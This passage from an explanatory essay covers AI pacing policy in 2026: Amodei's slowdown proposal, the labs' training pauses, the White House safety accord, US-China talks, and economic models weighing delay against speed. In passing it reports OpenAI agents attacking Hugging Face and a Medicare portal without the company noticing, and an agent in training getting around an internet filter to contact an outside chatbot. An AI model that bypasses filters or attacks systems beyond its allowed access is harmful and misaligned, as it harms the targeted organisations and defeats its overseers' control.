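2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The second step needs help from governments, because competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, so he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

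Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. Both men have a commercial interest in such a deal, since a shared speed limit would make it harder for anyone to overtake them. They also have a commercial reason to oppose it, because better models bring in more revenue.

Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but nobody has measured how much. The best evidence comes from the summer's break-ins. Anthropic found three of its own within two days of starting to look, so a little time spent checking can reveal a lot. But these were mostly failures of ordinary precautions, and an extra year might do much less for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi makes a similar objection to Amodei's November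 sequel, which proposes principles for AI legislation. He thinks Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under a policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would do so only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same difficulty across the industry, where a company that slows down alone risks falling behind. The change fits the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a developer's precautions depend on the size of its lead.

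Yet after the break-ins, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work, though no law required it. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

| Company and month | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
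| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of its models' hacking ability, and the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and running its most capable models with tools | No end date announced |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI began the September pause after an agent in training got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

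These pauses were too short and too narrow to slow AI much. If time horizons double every four months, even a complete two-week standstill loses only about 8 per cent of growth. OpenAI's researchers were still using agents heavily in October, so a lot of work clearly continued. Competition didn't prevent the pauses, partly because the two leading companies were in trouble at the same time and neither could gain much on the other.

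### Governments that want to stay ahead

The American government opposes a general slowdown. VOA reports that at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his preferred word for AI. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, argues that the country's best protection against foreign AI is American developers keeping their lead. He called them "our shield" in remarks quoted by The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026).

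Bessent is right that a better model can find weaknesses in software before an enemy's model exploits them. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal were American, and a lead over China does not protect against them. The lead could also justify slowing down. If American developers are a year ahead, they can spend six months on safety and still be in front.

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, also criticized Amodei's proposal, calling it an attempt to hold China back and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

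The US government has sometimes delayed AI models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. These measures kept models from customers but didn't stop the companies from training new ones.

### The case for going faster

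Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the economist Philip Trammell accept that new technology can threaten human survival. But in their paper "Existential Risk and Growth", they argue that faster growth can lower the total risk in two ways.

Faster progress can shorten a dangerous period. If a stage of technology carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk is 33 per cent over 40 years and 18 per cent over 20 years.

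Second, growth can pay for safety. As people get richer, an extra dollar of spending matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they become willing to give up more for protection. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) restates the model's formula for the risk in a given year:

yearly risk = constant × *C*^ε × *x*^β

*C* is consumption and *x* is the share of output that people consume instead of giving it up for safety. The exponents ε and β determine how strongly each affects the risk. Suppose both exponents are 1, output grows fourfold, and people cut the share they consume from 100 to 40 per cent. Their consumption rises to 1.6 times its old level, while the yearly risk falls to 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 times its old level.

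This result depends on people choosing to pay for safety. A society that weighed all the consequences might do so, but a developer in a race has much less reason to. *The Economics of p(doom)* also points out that the formula describes an economy that humans still control. If AI systems ran the economy with values that people had fixed before anyone realised growth was dangerous, they might underestimate the risk and spend too little on reducing it.

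The argument for moving faster to shorten the dangerous period holds if the danger depends on how long we stay at some level of technology. If the danger comes from each new model instead, moving faster releases the same models in less time. That doesn't reduce the risk, and it increases the risk if haste makes each release more dangerous.

### How much delay is worth it?

In an invented example, the world faces a 0.5 per cent risk of catastrophe each year from causes such as pandemics and nuclear war. A new technology would end this background risk, but might cause a catastrophe when it arrives. The total background risk before then is about 39 per cent if the technology takes the slow path and arrives in 100 years, and about 22 per cent if it takes the fast path and arrives in 50.

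Suppose careful work on the slow path limits the technology's one-off risk to 10 per cent. The world's chance of survival is then 0.61 × 0.9, or about 55 per cent. The fast path is safer only if its one-off risk is below about 30 per cent, since 0.78 × 0.7 is also about 55 per cent. If the technology ended only half of the background risk, this limit would fall to about 21 per cent.

The limit also depends on the length of the delay.

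| Background risk per year | Extra years on the slow path | The fast path is safer if its one-off risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 30% |
| 0.5% | 2 | 10.9% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 14.4% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 10.2% |

Amodei is asking for a delay of a year or two, not fifty. With a background risk of 0.5 per cent a year, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the technology's own risk by about one percentage point. McAleese guessed that each extra year of safety research lowers the risk from AI by one point, in which case the delay would remove about twice as much risk as it adds. His guess could easily be wrong, but the case for speed is much weaker against a short delay than against a long one.

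Delay also causes deaths that this example ignores. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die every year, so if advanced AI could prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. But lowering the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, even without counting future generations. A year's delay would therefore be worth it if it lowered that chance by even a tenth of a percentage point.

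### Sharing the gains

Governments could share the gains from AI by taxing them, as Basu's proposed wealth tax would, or by owning part of the companies. Either could make people richer without giving them more control over machines. In the earlier example, 1,000 owners each gained $100 million from a project that exposed everyone to an expected loss of $125. If a public fund took half of the project, the private owners would still gain $50 million each and go ahead. Everyone else would receive $6.25 each, which wouldn't cover their expected loss. To protect people in this example, public ownership would have to include the power to refuse the project.

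Shares don't always bring that power. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5 per cent of all listed shares in the world, including some of Meta's, but Mark Zuckerberg alone holds a majority of Meta's votes. By contrast, when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a charity that exists to benefit humanity kept the right to appoint the board with only about a quarter of the shares. But even the right owner needs to know what the machines are doing, and nine months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without the company noticing.

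Sharing the gains may do more for people's political independence, because someone with an income from capital has less to fear from losing a job. But the government may keep control of that income. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from invested oil revenue since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut.

### When sharing and slowing conflict

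Two years after that cut, Mike Dunleavy won the race for governor after promising Alaskans a much larger dividend. An AI dividend could create similar pressure. If a public fund paid every adult $800 a year from the profits of AI companies, a safety law that halved those profits would cost each voter $400 a year. People who now have little to lose from strict rules would then have a reason to oppose them. They wouldn't necessarily be wrong, since people who share in both the gains and the risks can weigh one against the other. But the risk would be easier to forget than a payment that arrives every year. A fund that invested in the whole economy would give voters less reason to oppose safety laws.

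Norway tried to share the gains from its oil while slowing extraction. In 1974 its government recommended a moderate pace, with a ceiling of about 90 million tonnes a year for oil and gas together. By the early 2000s the country was producing more than twice that. Slowing down was easier for Norway than it is for an AI developer, because oil left under the sea can be extracted later, whereas a developer that waits may lose its customers for good.

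A tax on computing power would slow AI and raise money, but these aims conflict. A tax high enough to stop companies from expanding would raise less, and a government that relied on the revenue would want them to expand.

Slowing can also make the gains less equal. If the leading companies agree on a speed limit, they may protect their own profits from newcomers. Chip restrictions have a similar effect between countries. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping warned of "new historical injustices" if access to AI remains unequal. China itself would benefit from wider access, but poor countries outside the race would lose if rich ones kept the best models to themselves.

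### The White House accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September, with voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord does not ask the companies to slow AI or share its gains. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president at the time praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The White House was nevertheless considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

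Officials and the companies set the first deadlines on 3 December (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for checking, among other things, that models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways |
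| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls; aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

None of these commitments was due yet in early December. They address what went wrong in the summer. A competent auditor might have noticed, for instance, that some of OpenAI's usual monitoring wasn't running on the July tests. But the commitments don't limit how fast a company may improve its models, or require it to stop if the auditor finds something dangerous.

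The companies will also hire their own auditors. Arthur Andersen, which the energy company Enron paid for both audits and consulting, approved Enron's accounts for years before Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by restricting such consulting and creating a public body to inspect auditors. The evaluators in Amodei's plan would have closer access than ordinary auditors, but would also need protection from the companies they evaluate.

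### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Four days before the accord, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The two governments differ slightly on the dialogue's name and timing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange of the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" *by* November, and China's State Council as promising the next exchange of the "AI Dialogue" *in* November.

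According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the American side also wanted to share good ways of testing advanced models and to keep human judgment in control. Such talks could reduce the fear that drives a race, since each side would learn something about the other's precautions. But the talks don't cover the pace of development, and the United States tightened its chip restrictions the same week Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

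At that meeting, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, which goes further than the Geneva talks have. But no written statement contains this agreement, and Bessent's wording covers only "major" military actions. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a formal session of the dialogue, unless they count the conversation in Shenzhen.

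The warning channel is the most practical part of the plan, though EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The United States and the Soviet Union settled such details in a 1972 agreement to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies. They specified which signals ships should use and met every year to discuss incidents, and the arrangement lasted through some of the worst years of the Cold War.

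However, a government may not see an attack by AI agents the way a captain sees another ship. If the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July had been Chinese, the US government would have had nothing to report until the victim disclosed the attack.
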